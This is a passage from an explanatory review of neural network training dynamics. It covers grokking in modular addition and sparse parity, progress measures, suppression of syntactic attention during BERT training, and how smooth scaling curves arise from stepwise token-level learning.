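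The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. Each training step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch (a pass through the training data). They used strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent, but test accuracy approached that level only after about 10,000 epochs. The test loss also dropped suddenly. Since loss is a continuous measure, the all-or-nothing scoring of accuracy can't fully explain the jump.

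### How the network adds

The network represents each number a as a position on a circle, at the angle 2πka/p, where p is the modulus and k is a frequency. Adding the angles for two numbers gives the angle for their sum modulo p, because a full turn returns to the same position.

1. The embedding, which turns each token into its initial code, gives the sine and cosine of the angles for a and b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these together to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle. They rely on identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
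3. The output weights compare the combined angle with the angle of every candidate answer c, and add up the results over a few frequencies:

score of c = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the full score at every frequency. For example, if p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the sum is 9, which wraps around to 2.

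| Candidate c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong answers by only 0.38 with one frequency but by 1.60 with two, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other.

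The candidates are much closer together with a modulus of 113. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so using both frequencies rules it out. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Several tests supported this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variance in activity. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while keeping only the key frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent. The proposed circuit therefore does the task better alone than the full network does, which is rare for circuits in language models. Four more networks with different seeds used the same algorithm,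 but each with a different set of three or four frequencies.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Once they knew the algorithm, the researchers could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They wrote the network's logits as a sum of waves in a and b, deleted some of the waves, and computed the loss from the remaining waves.

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the waves at the key frequencies (and a constant). It is low if the trigonometric circuit can solve the task without the rest of the network.
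- **Excluded loss** removes only the waves at the key frequencies, and the researchers measured it on the training data. Memorised answers should spread over many frequencies, so deleting a few hardly affects them. A network that depends on the trigonometric circuit will do badly.

The two measures divide training into three phases.

| | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
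|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | High | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |

The usual training and test curves stay flat for the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. The rise in excluded loss over this period shows that the network is relying less on memorised pairs and more on the trigonometric circuit to produce the same training answers. All five seeds went through these phases. Memorisation ended around epoch 1,400 in every run, but the later phases began at different times.

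### Why test accuracy jumps during cleanup

The memorising weights and the trigonometric circuit both favour the right answer on a training example. On a test example, the memorising weights still add to the logits, but they have no information about that pair and can strongly favour a wrong answer.

Suppose the trigonometric circuit gives the right answer a logit 5 higher than a wrong one, and the memorising weights add 8 to the wrong one. The wrong answer then leads by 3, and if those are the only two options, the right answer has a probability of 0.05. If weight decay reduces the memorised contribution from 8 to 3, the right answer leads by 2 and its probability rises to 0.88, even though the trigonometric circuit is no stronger than before. Restricted loss falls earlier than test loss because it leaves out most of the interference from memorisation.

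The circuit formation and cleanup phases overlap. Restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, so the circuit is still improving while the memorising weights disappear. Both changes contribute to the jump in test accuracy, which happens thousands of epochs after the circuit starts to form.

Nanda and colleagues think weight decay drives the change. The sum of the squared weights fell gradually during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. When they trained without weight decay, the network never generalised and excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit didn't form. However, weight decay acts on every weight, so the experiment doesn't isolate the circuit. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also led to grokking at some settings, so weight decay isn't the only method that works.

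The network generalised immediately when trained on at least 60 per cent of the pairs, but did not generalise within 40,000 epochs when trained on 10 or 20 per cent. The researchers also trained a two-layer transformer to predict repeated sequences, a task that requires induction heads. When the transformer was given new sequences at every step, training and test loss dropped suddenly together, but with only 512 training examples, test loss dropped much later than training loss. A sudden transition can therefore occur with or without grokking, depending on whether the training set is small enough to memorise.

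### Competition between circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reason why weight decay removes the memorising weights in particular. The paper calls a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Even at perfect training accuracy, larger logits still reduce the loss by making the network more confident in the right answers, but weight decay penalises the larger weights that usually produce them. Training can keep the logits large with smaller weights by shifting weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one.

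"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" argues that a network will grok if it can learn a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. To check that these conditions are enough, the researchers simulated a network made of two lookup tables, one correct on all the data and one correct only on the training data. Each table's strength was the product of two numbers, so a table grew slowly if one of its numbers was very small. When the generalising table was efficient but slow, test loss fell late. When the generalising table was inefficient, test loss never fell, and when it grew as fast as the memorising table, test loss fell without a delay.

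In one of their addition runs, chosen at random, training accuracy was perfect by step 200. By step 1,500, the trigonometric circuit contributed more to the correct answer's logit than memorisation did. Test loss began to fall only at about step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. The measurements probably overstate the trigonometric circuit's share, because nobody has worked out how the network memorises and the researchers counted everything outside the trigonometric part as memorisation.

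The theory also predicts that memorising is more efficient than generalising on small enough training sets and less efficient on large ones. A memorising circuit needs extra weight for each new example, whereas the trigonometric circuit handles any number with the same weights. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size, and they tested four predictions.

First, they measured how efficient each circuit is by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that the trigonometric circuit produced almost all of the output. To produce a logit of a given size, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the generalising ones did not. The efficiencies varied a lot between seeds.

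The second prediction was that grokking should be reversible. The researchers took a network that had learned addition perfectly and kept training it on only some of the pairs. When the number of pairs was below a certain threshold, test accuracy fell to almost zero, which they call ungrokking. The network lost the ability to generalise without seeing anything new, unlike the forgetting that often happens when networks learn new skills.

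Third, the strength of weight decay should not affect where the collapse happens, because it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. The test accuracy curves for different strengths overlapped almost perfectly. Most of the other tasks gave similar results.

The fourth, more tentative prediction was that a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits, with only middling test accuracy, if they are about equally efficient. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended up in this state. Others stayed in it for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

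Ungrokking is the most persuasive of these results because a difference in efficiency can explain why the network loses the trigonometric circuit even though that circuit still gets every training example right. If the network had only found the circuit by chance late in training, it would have no obvious reason to lose it.

The critical dataset size is less precise than the theory suggests, as the researchers acknowledge. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached a test accuracy of roughly 70 per cent, while ungrokking networks reached the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. The path of training evidently affects which circuits a network finds. A result from Nanda and colleagues is also awkward for the theory. With a modulus of 53, their networks never generalised at the usual weight decay but did when it was five times as strong. The theory allows weight decay to affect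 speed, so perhaps the weaker setting only made the networks too slow to generalise before training ended.

A bigger gap is that some networks grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, but they did not test this.

### Hidden progress in sparse parity

In sparse parity, the input is a list of n values, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network must learn which k positions matter. With n = 40 and k = 3, there are 9,880 possible sets of positions. A partly correct set is no better than chance, because the product of the values at two correct positions and one wrong one matches the label only half the time.

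*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) argues that the network does not solve this task by random search, even though its error stays near 50 per cent for a long time and then falls abruptly. A random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately, but none of the paper's million runs did. Runs that started from the same weights also solved the task at similar times, even when they used different random data.

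Their explanation is that the gradient differs slightly between the relevant and irrelevant positions from the beginning, and training amplifies the difference. They proved this for an idealised network that splits the inputs into k groups, each containing one relevant input, then takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums together. With three groups, the average gradient does not change the irrelevant weights and increases each relevant weight w at a rate of w².

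Suppose there are 100 inputs per group and every weight starts at 1. The relevant weights reach 10 after 0.9 units of time and 100 after 0.99 units. The error is almost exactly 50 per cent at the start, about a third when the relevant weights reach 10, and zero when they reach 100. The relevant weights grow throughout the plateau, but at first they are too small to outweigh the irrelevant inputs. Their growth also accelerates, so the late drop in error partly reflects this faster growth.

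In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew gradually while the loss and accuracy were flat, and it behaved differently when they trained on random labels. Unlike restricted loss, it can be computed without knowing the solution the network will learn.

The addition network's circuit is partly built during its plateau, but memorised answers outweigh the circuit's output on test examples. The parity experiments used new examples at every step, so the networks had nothing to memorise and the plateau was not grokking. The networks' curves stayed flat because the relevant weights were still too weak.

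Sparse parity does produce grokking when the training set is small. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studied this case with 1,000 training examples and a network of 1,000 hidden neurons. At each stage of training, the researchers removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights until the network's predictions changed. Before the jump in test accuracy, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards, six or eight neurons were enough in all five runs. The correct answer depends on three inputs, each 1 or −1, so eight neurons could handle one of the eight possible combinations each. The researchers also found a way to do the task with six.

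The incoming weights of those few neurons grew rapidly, while the rest of the network slowly decayed. This supports the idea of competing circuits, although the researchers only observed the growth and did not intervene on it. The growth began only slightly before test accuracy jumped, so it gave much less warning than the internal change in modular addition.

Merrill and colleagues also cast doubt on the term "memorisation". In a transformer trained on modular addition, test accuracy was above chance before grokking. It matched the share of test pairs that appeared in the training set in reverse order, so the network had apparently learned that order doesn't matter before it learned to add.

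### Measures that do not depend on the finished algorithm

Restricted and excluded loss are of little use as a warning, because Nanda and colleagues had to work out the finished algorithm before they could compute them. The key frequencies differ between seeds, so a second run on the same task needs its own analysis. Barez and colleagues describe this as typical of progress measures.

Nanda and colleagues suggest a partial fix: computing the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest value. This gave broadly similar curves without the need to identify the key frequencies, but the method still assumes that the network adds by combining waves. They also say that their measures cannot predict when the jump will happen.

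Merrill and colleagues measure how many neurons a network needs, which requires no such assumption and no test data. But this number changes at the same time as the test loss, so it can't be used to predict the change in advance.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) took a more general approach in *Two Speeds of Learning*. They split a network into the final layer, which turns an internal representation into logits, and the layers before it. They then measured how well the representation separates inputs with different correct answers. One test reduces the representation to fewer and fewer random dimensions to find when a flat boundary can no longer separate these inputs. Measuring separation this way requires the correct labels but not knowledge of the network's algorithm.

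On modular addition, sparse parity and a task of combining permutations, the representation improved gradually before test accuracy jumped, while the final layer had overfitted the training examples. This is consistent with a circuit developing while the network still relies on memorised answers. Measuring the quality of the representation is easier to apply across tasks than restricted loss, but it does not identify which components are responsible for the improvement or what they compute.

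In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) branched off from many points in a training run, briefly raised or lowered weight decay, restored it, and recorded when each branch generalised. They did this for 70 runs across three tasks. Early changes shifted when the network generalised, but in no consistent order. Later changes had a consistent effect, even though test accuracy was still at chance. Larger increases in weight decay made the network generalise sooner, and larger decreases delayed it.

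In one run, the orderly effect appeared at around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, and the network reached 95 per cent test accuracy at about epoch 9,600. This is good evidence of a change during the plateau, but the method is not a practical early warning, because the run required 3,310 branches and the researchers could calculate the effect only after the branches had generalised.

Lin and Wang also tried the older measures on judging whether two numbers are both odd or both even. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss, so the long lead in modular addition is not a general feature of grokking.

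*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites a method that predicts grokking from the frequency pattern of the training loss early in a run, without looking inside the network. Other proposed measures, including the local learning coefficient, are based on the shape of the loss landscape. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) sets three requirements for such measures. Changing the measured quantity should change when the network generalises, its predictions should have a known accuracy, and the same threshold should work across tasks and seeds. The paper finds no earlier account that meets all three and proposes spectral entropy as a candidate.

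### Grokking without a hidden circuit

A late rise in test accuracy doesn't establish that a circuit was forming beforehand. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. They attribute the delay to how training and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. Chou and colleagues re-examined an image-classification example of this kind and found that the unusual set-up had caused the representation to deteriorate early in training. They regard the apparent grokking as an artefact.

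The pattern also occurs outside neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) report it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. They suggest that it may arise in any model whose search for a solution balances error against complexity. Efficiency, as Varma and colleagues define it, is one version of that balance, but linear regression has no attention heads or neurons that could compete.

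## Attention to syntax in BERT, and what happens when it is suppressed during training

The grokking experiments mostly varied weight decay, which acts on every weight in a network. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* describes a more targeted intervention on BERT, a language model with 12 layers. The researchers found that, over a short stretch of training, some of BERT's attention heads start to attend to grammatically related words. Just after this, the model becomes much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To test whether this ability depends on that kind of attention, they penalised or rewarded the attention during training.

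### Heads that follow a parse

BERT is a masked language model. It reads a passage with some tokens hidden (15 per cent in these runs) and predicts each hidden token from the words on both sides. Its loss is the average prediction error on these tokens.

A dependency parse links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, its parent. The main verb has no parent. For "The old dog chased cats", the parse is:

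| Word | Parent | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The | dog | determiner |
| old | dog | adjective |
| dog | chased | subject |
| cats | chased | object |

If a head's strongest attention links "old" to "dog", and it does the same for other adjectives and their nouns, it mirrors the adjective relation. The paper calls this kind of specialisation syntactic attention structure. To measure it, the researchers found the word that each head linked most strongly to a given word, in either direction, and checked whether it was the parent. They then picked the best head for each relation and pooled the results:

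unlabelled attachment score = parents found by each relation's best head / all word–parent pairs

If the best head for adjectives finds 80 of 100 parents and the best head for objects finds 60 of 300, the score over those two relations is 140/400, or 0.35.

The researchers tested grammatical ability on BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and one with an error, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The researchers hid each token in a sentence in turn and added up the log probabilities that BERT gave to the hidden tokens. BERT gets a pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher total, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

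### Structure first, then grammar

In all three seeds, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. To date the changes within this drop, the researchers looked for the point where a measure f accelerates most:

break = the step t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

If the attachment score rises from 0.20 to 0.22 over 5,000 steps and then to 0.50 over the next 5,000, the middle step gets a value of 0.28 − 0.02 = 0.26. The formula can show when a transition occurred but not whether there was one, because even a smooth curve has a point of greatest acceleration.

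The curves are better evidence. The attachment score rose sharply at the start of the loss drop and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and during the second part of the drop BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply, averaging 74 per cent by step 100,000. The apparently single drop in aggregate loss therefore includes an internal change followed by a change in behaviour.

Both transitions remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, such as the amount of attention on the correct word. The learning rate had stopped rising at step 10,000, well before the drop. Five public BERT runs gave compatible results, but their checkpoints were too far apart to show which change came first.

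Accuracy on a few of the 67 BLiMP sets fell when the attention structure appeared, which the average does not show. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, also found uneven progress in small Llama models and in Pythia. Many grammatical phenomena followed a standard learning curve, but others did not.

### Penalising attention during training

Across 25 finished BERT models with different seeds, the attachment score did not predict either BLiMP accuracy or loss, which gave reason to doubt that the structure matters. Removing heads from a finished model would not settle the question, because the rest of the network may have adapted to a structure that it could have done without, which the researchers compare to the human tailbone.

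They instead added a term to the training loss, known as a regulariser:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × sum over word–parent pairs of (strongest attention from word to parent + strongest attention from parent to word)

"Strongest" here means the highest value in any head of any layer. A positive λ suppresses attention between syntactic neighbours and a negative λ promotes it. If the strongest attention from "old" to "dog" is 0.6 in one head and the strongest from "dog" to "old" is 0.3 in another, the pair adds 0.9λ. The network cannot avoid the penalty by moving the attention to a different head, because the penalty would then apply to that head. An automatic parser parsed the Wikipedia text. This method only pushes activations in one direction, whereas clamping, which was used on induction subcircuits, fixes them.

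The table gives averages over three seeds. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the researchers trained each model further on every task before testing it.

| Attention to syntax | Steps | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 100,000 | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| | 300,000 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 100,000 | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| | 300,000 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
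| Promoted throughout | 100,000 | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| | 300,000 | 2.17 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 100,000 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| | 300,000 | 1.55 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

### Which abilities need the structure

When attention to syntax was suppressed throughout training, neither the attachment score nor BLiMP accuracy had a clear transition. Between steps 100,000 and 300,000, the suppressed model almost caught up with the ordinary one on GLUE but fell further behind on BLiMP. If the penalty had only slowed all learning, both scores should have recovered. The contrast is good evidence that the intervention affects grammar in particular, though the standard errors on BLiMP are as high as 0.05. The suppressed model's loss also stayed well above the ordinary model's, so the damage wasn't confined to grammar.

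*Sudden Drops in the Loss* concludes that syntactic attention structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. That seems too strong for BLiMP as a whole, because at step 300,000 the suppressed model scored 12 points above guessing, about half the ordinary model's 25. The researchers concede that the suppressed model eventually learns other ways to represent some of what it would normally learn through the structure.

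Models trained to promote attention to syntax developed it sooner and had lower loss early in training, but they ended with the highest loss of the four groups. At step 300,000, the geometric mean of the probability they assigned to the correct token was about 11 per cent, against 21 per cent for ordinary BERT. They still did at least as well as ordinary BERT on BLiMP, so attention to syntax can support grammatical judgements even in a model that is much worse at predicting words.

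In the promoted models, BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply before the attachment score levelled off. The researchers suggest that the structure only has to reach some threshold. If all 25 finished models had passed that threshold, this could also explain why the score did not predict grammatical ability across them.

### What the suppressed model learns instead

The suppressed model's loss had an earlier break, at around step 6,000, and for a while it outperformed both the ordinary and the promoted models. The researchers infer that attention to syntax normally competes with another useful strategy. To identify that strategy, they hid one token in segments of various lengths and measured the probability the model gave to the hidden token. The suppressed model began to improve on long segments at the break, and later on shorter and shorter ones. Its attention also depended less on distance,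 so the nearest words no longer received most of it. The researchers think the model uses the general content of a passage and depends less on which words are close together.

The evidence from attention is weaker than it looks. A word's parent is often close by, so penalizing attention to parents partly penalizes attention to nearby words, and could make attention less local even if the model had no rival strategy. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the suppressed model's attention is more or less concentrated on a few tokens. The segment test is more convincing because it measures predictions. However, the learning rate was still rising at step 6,000, which may have contributed to this break.

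The same test found transitions that the loss curve did not show. After step 6,000, the suppressed model's validation loss declined smoothly, but its predictions improved in a series of jumps, first for the longest segments and then for shorter ones. Ordinary BERT seemed to improve at every length at once, which may be why its loss dropped so visibly. Its jumps may also have come one after another, since the checkpoints were further apart by then and could have missed the order. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) later used the same formula for a break to search for hidden transitions more systematically.

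### Suppressing the structure only at the start

If the two strategies compete, a model might benefit from learning the alternative first. The researchers trained more models with λ at 0.001, then set it to zero after different numbers of steps. When they removed the penalty at step 3,000, the attachment score spiked earlier and by more than in ordinary BERT. The later they removed it, the later and smaller the spike was, until there was no clear spike.

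Removing the penalty during the suppressed model's own transition, at around step 6,000, led to worse loss, GLUE and BLiMP results than removing it earlier or later. The pattern was similar when each model was tested 50,000 steps after the penalty was removed, so differences in remaining training time do not explain it. The researchers suspect that changing the training objective during a transition can do lasting damage.

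They suggest that early suppression helps because the model first learns broad associations between the words in a passage, which later help it learn syntax. They compare this to pretraining, in which a model learns general patterns before a specific task. Their explanation remains a conjecture, since they did not isolate the associations or test whether learning syntax depends on them.

The benefit was also small and temporary. At step 100,000, the loss was 1.75 with early suppression and 1.77 without. This gap probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the 3,000-step version for having the lowest test loss at that same checkpoint. By step 300,000, both losses were 1.55. Early suppression therefore made training faster but did not clearly improve the final model. However, the two models' predictions still differed more than those of two ordinary runs with different seeds.

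### Simplicity bias and the order of learning

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions before complex ones. It can be harmful if a simple function works well enough to keep the network from learning a better one. The researchers argue that attention to syntax is such a function, because a pattern that people can interpret must be fairly simple.

They also measured the intrinsic dimension of BERT's representations, roughly the number of independent directions in which the representations vary. It declined for most of training, with a steep fall just before the attention structure appeared. It then rose until BLiMP accuracy began to increase sharply. The researchers interpret the fall as the model settling on a simple solution and the rise as a period of rapid memorisation.

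The timing does not fit this explanation neatly. The attention structure normally appears around step 20,000, but the suppressed model begins to learn the alternative strategy around step 6,000. If networks learn simpler functions first, the alternative seems simpler than the attention structure. The fact that people can easily interpret a pattern also does not mean that a network can easily learn it.

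Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, offer a more precise account, in which the order depends on how strongly each pattern is present in the data. They analyse a single attention layer that must find the one informative token in a sequence of noise. That token carries several hidden features, and a head specialises by aligning with one of them. In a simplified case, the alignment at first grows as

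alignment at time t = initial alignment × e^(Ct)

Here C measures how sharply the loss curves downwards in the direction of the feature. An alignment that starts at 0.001 reaches 0.1 after 4.6 units of time if C is 1, and after 2.3 if C is 2. The amount of data the head needs to specialise is also proportional to 1/C. When models are trained to completion on progressively larger datasets, their heads pick up the strongest feature first and weaker ones later. The order in which heads learn features can therefore come from the amount of evidence in the data as well as from the path of training.

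To see whether data matters in the same way for BERT, Catteau and colleagues trained a four-layer version on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences. With small sets, the models overfitted early and did not develop the attention structure. With large enough sets, the structure appeared abruptly alongside a drop in loss. This happened at four learning rates spanning a factor of eight, so the transition is less likely to result from one poorly chosen rate. However, the four most common grammatical relations all emerged at about the same dataset size, so this experiment did not reproduce the strongest-to-weakest order. That order appeared in a separate task with artificial sequences.

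### Whether the penalty hits only syntax

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* accepts that the grammatical ability may depend on something closely associated with the attention structure, not on the structure itself. It notes that the rise in BLiMP accuracy followed the structure even when the structure's timing was changed. This makes a coincidence of timing unlikely, but the structure and the accuracy gain could still both depend on attention to nearby words. A useful control would penalise attention to words that are just as close but have no syntactic link.

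A high attachment score also doesn't prove that a head uses syntax. A head that always attends to the next word would find the parent of "old" in "old dog", and of many other adjectives, without representing grammar. Attention weights are also an imperfect guide to what information moves between words, and the model may not use what a head copies.

More direct tests focus on the words that decide a particular grammatical judgement. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares each head's attention from the critical word to the relevant context word before and after performance improves on five BLiMP phenomena. This is more specific than matching a whole parse, but it still only observes attention. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) goes further by testing which heads in Pythia are necessary and sufficient for subject–verb agreement.

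### The same penalty in GPT-2

To test whether the BERT results carry over to models that read only from left to right, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, applied a similar penalty to two-layer GPT-2 models. In the ordinary model, the attachment score jumped between 16 and 64 million training tokens. With λ at 0.001, it rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, and with λ at 0.01 it hardly rose. After the point where the transition usually occurs, BLiMP scores were highest without the penalty and lowest with the stronger one. This extends the main result to a second architecture, though a stronger penalty could also do more damage to the model in general.

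The order of events was similar in Pythia, where the attachment score jumped at about 512 million tokens and BLiMP accuracy rose steeply immediately afterwards. The order was less clear in GPT-2, where BLiMP accuracy started rising at about 4 million tokens, paused around the time of the jump, and then rose again. Evidently, a model can learn some of what BLiMP measures before the attention structure forms.

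Aoyama and Wilcox were mainly interested in how well language models predict human reading times. People tend to read a word more slowly if a model gives it a low probability. In most of their datasets, the models predicted reading times best around the time the specialised heads formed, then got worse as training continued. Models with suppressed attention to syntax tended to end up predicting reading times better than ordinary models, despite scoring lower on BLiMP.

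Removing heads one at a time from trained models gave no such clear result. Aoyama and Wilcox computed 200 correlations between how specialised the heads were and how removing them affected the model's match with reading times, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They suggest that the transition matters mainly because it changes what the model learns afterwards, and removing a head from a finished model cannot undo that learning.

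## Smooth average loss made of many sudden changes

When researchers suppressed BERT's attention to syntax, its validation loss fell smoothly while its predictions improved in jumps. The loss curve did not show the jumps because they came at different times for different kinds of text. The same may be true of ordinary language models, whose aggregate loss usually falls so regularly that a simple formula describes it. To check for sudden changes that the aggregate might hide, researchers have examined the losses on individual tokens, single directions in the weights and, in one small network, the attention heads.

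### How steps add up to a smooth curve

Suppose the loss on each token in a test set stays constant, drops by an amount Δ at some training step τ, and then stays constant again. Every token has the same Δ but its own τ. At step a, the tokens that have yet to drop are those with τ later than a, so

average loss at step a = final loss + Δ × (share of tokens with τ > a)

If that share falls as a power of a, the loss above its final value falls as the same power:

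share with τ > a = (a / a₀)^−α

average loss − final loss = Δ × (a / a₀)^−α

Here a₀ is the step at which the first tokens drop. With a₀ = 100, α = 0.5 and Δ = 4, the numbers are:

| Step | Share of tokens yet to drop | Loss above its final value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1,600 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 6,400 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The remaining loss halves every time the number of steps quadruples, so the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Each drop lowers the average over a test set of a million tokens by only 0.000004.

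A smooth average loss can come from either sudden or gradual improvement on individual tokens. If every token's loss declined gradually along the same power law, the average would look identical to one made of sudden steps. An average of steps can reproduce any falling curve, as long as more of the steps come where the curve is steeper. Researchers therefore have to look at tokens separately to find out whether they improve suddenly. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), averaging may also discard information that would help predict how well a model will do on particular tasks.

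### The quantisation hypothesis

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks learn in indivisible pieces called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and a network either has it or lacks it. The hypothesis assumes that networks learn the most useful quanta first and that the share of tokens that depend on the kth quantum is proportional to k^−(α+1), so a few quanta matter often and most matter rarely.

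If each token depends on one quantum and every quantum lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount, a network with the first n quanta has a loss above its floor proportional to n^−α. To get a training curve, Michaud and colleagues also assume that a quantum half as common takes twice as many steps to learn. The result is

loss above its floor after S steps ∝ S^−α/(α+1)

With α = 0.4, the exponent is about −0.29, and halving the remaining loss takes about 11 times as many steps.

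Researchers tested whether many sudden changes can produce a smooth average loss by training networks on a mixture of 500 sparse parity problems, each with its own three relevant input positions. Every input contained a marker for its problem, and some problems were much more common than others. The loss on each problem stayed on a plateau and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the total loss fell smoothly. This shows that sudden changes can add up to a smooth curve, though the researchers had built the data to have the right structure for it.

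The pattern was less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of several sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but more often it improved at several. Borrowing from genetics, they call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, and suggest that a polygenic token depends on many quanta. This is a reasonable extension, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since enough small quanta could produce any gradual improvement. They also compared finished models of different sizes, and the loss on the same token might change differently during a single training run.

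### When each token is learned

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens through training. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, and recorded its loss on each token of a fixed validation set. They then fitted each token's loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

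token loss at step a ≈ final level + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Δ is the size of the drop, and τ is its midpoint, which they call the token's learning time. λ is its sharpness. The middle 80 per cent of the drop takes about 4.4/λ, so doubling λ halves its duration.

The speed at which a token's loss falls is then a pulse, highest at τ and close to zero elsewhere. Wang and colleagues shifted all the pulses to a common centre and averaged them to get a typical pulse, g. If p(τ) is the share of tokens with learning time τ, the speed at which the aggregate loss falls should be roughly

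speed at step a ≈ sum over τ of p(τ) × g(a − τ)

This operation is a convolution, and it blurs the distribution of learning times. Suppose g places half of each drop in the interval that contains the learning time and a quarter in each neighbouring interval. If 40, 20 and 12 tokens are learned in three successive intervals, the middle interval receives the equivalent of 40/4 + 20/2 + 12/4 = 23 full drops, close to the 20 it would receive if every drop were instantaneous. When the pulses are narrow and similar, the shape of the loss curve therefore depends mainly on how many tokens are learned at each time.

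In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, learning times roughly followed a power law, and the convolution closely matched the measured speed. The order in which the model learned tokens was also plausible. On average, it learned frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a short context before those that needed a long one. It learned books, papers and general web text early, and code last.

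The study covers more than 110 runs of models with 290 million to 6 billion parameters, but most of these runs do not concern a training curve. Fifty vary the amount of training data for a 290-million-parameter model, from 1 to 35 billion tokens, and another 60 vary the model size, with 10 billion tokens each. The analysis gave similar results in both comparisons, but the largest model and the 300-billion-token run belong to separate experiments.

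Wang and colleagues also used learning times to choose training data. They used a reference model to estimate the learning times of a billion tokens, then ranked text samples by the share of their tokens that the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When they resumed training at step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked samples and fewer of the lowest-ranked, validation loss fell 11 per cent faster.

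A separate experiment on artificial arithmetic problems increased the share of examples that a reference run had learned soon after the point where training resumed. More validation examples then had their loss drop early, but the drops were no steeper. This is causal evidence that moving the drops earlier makes the average loss fall faster.

### How much the sigmoid builds in

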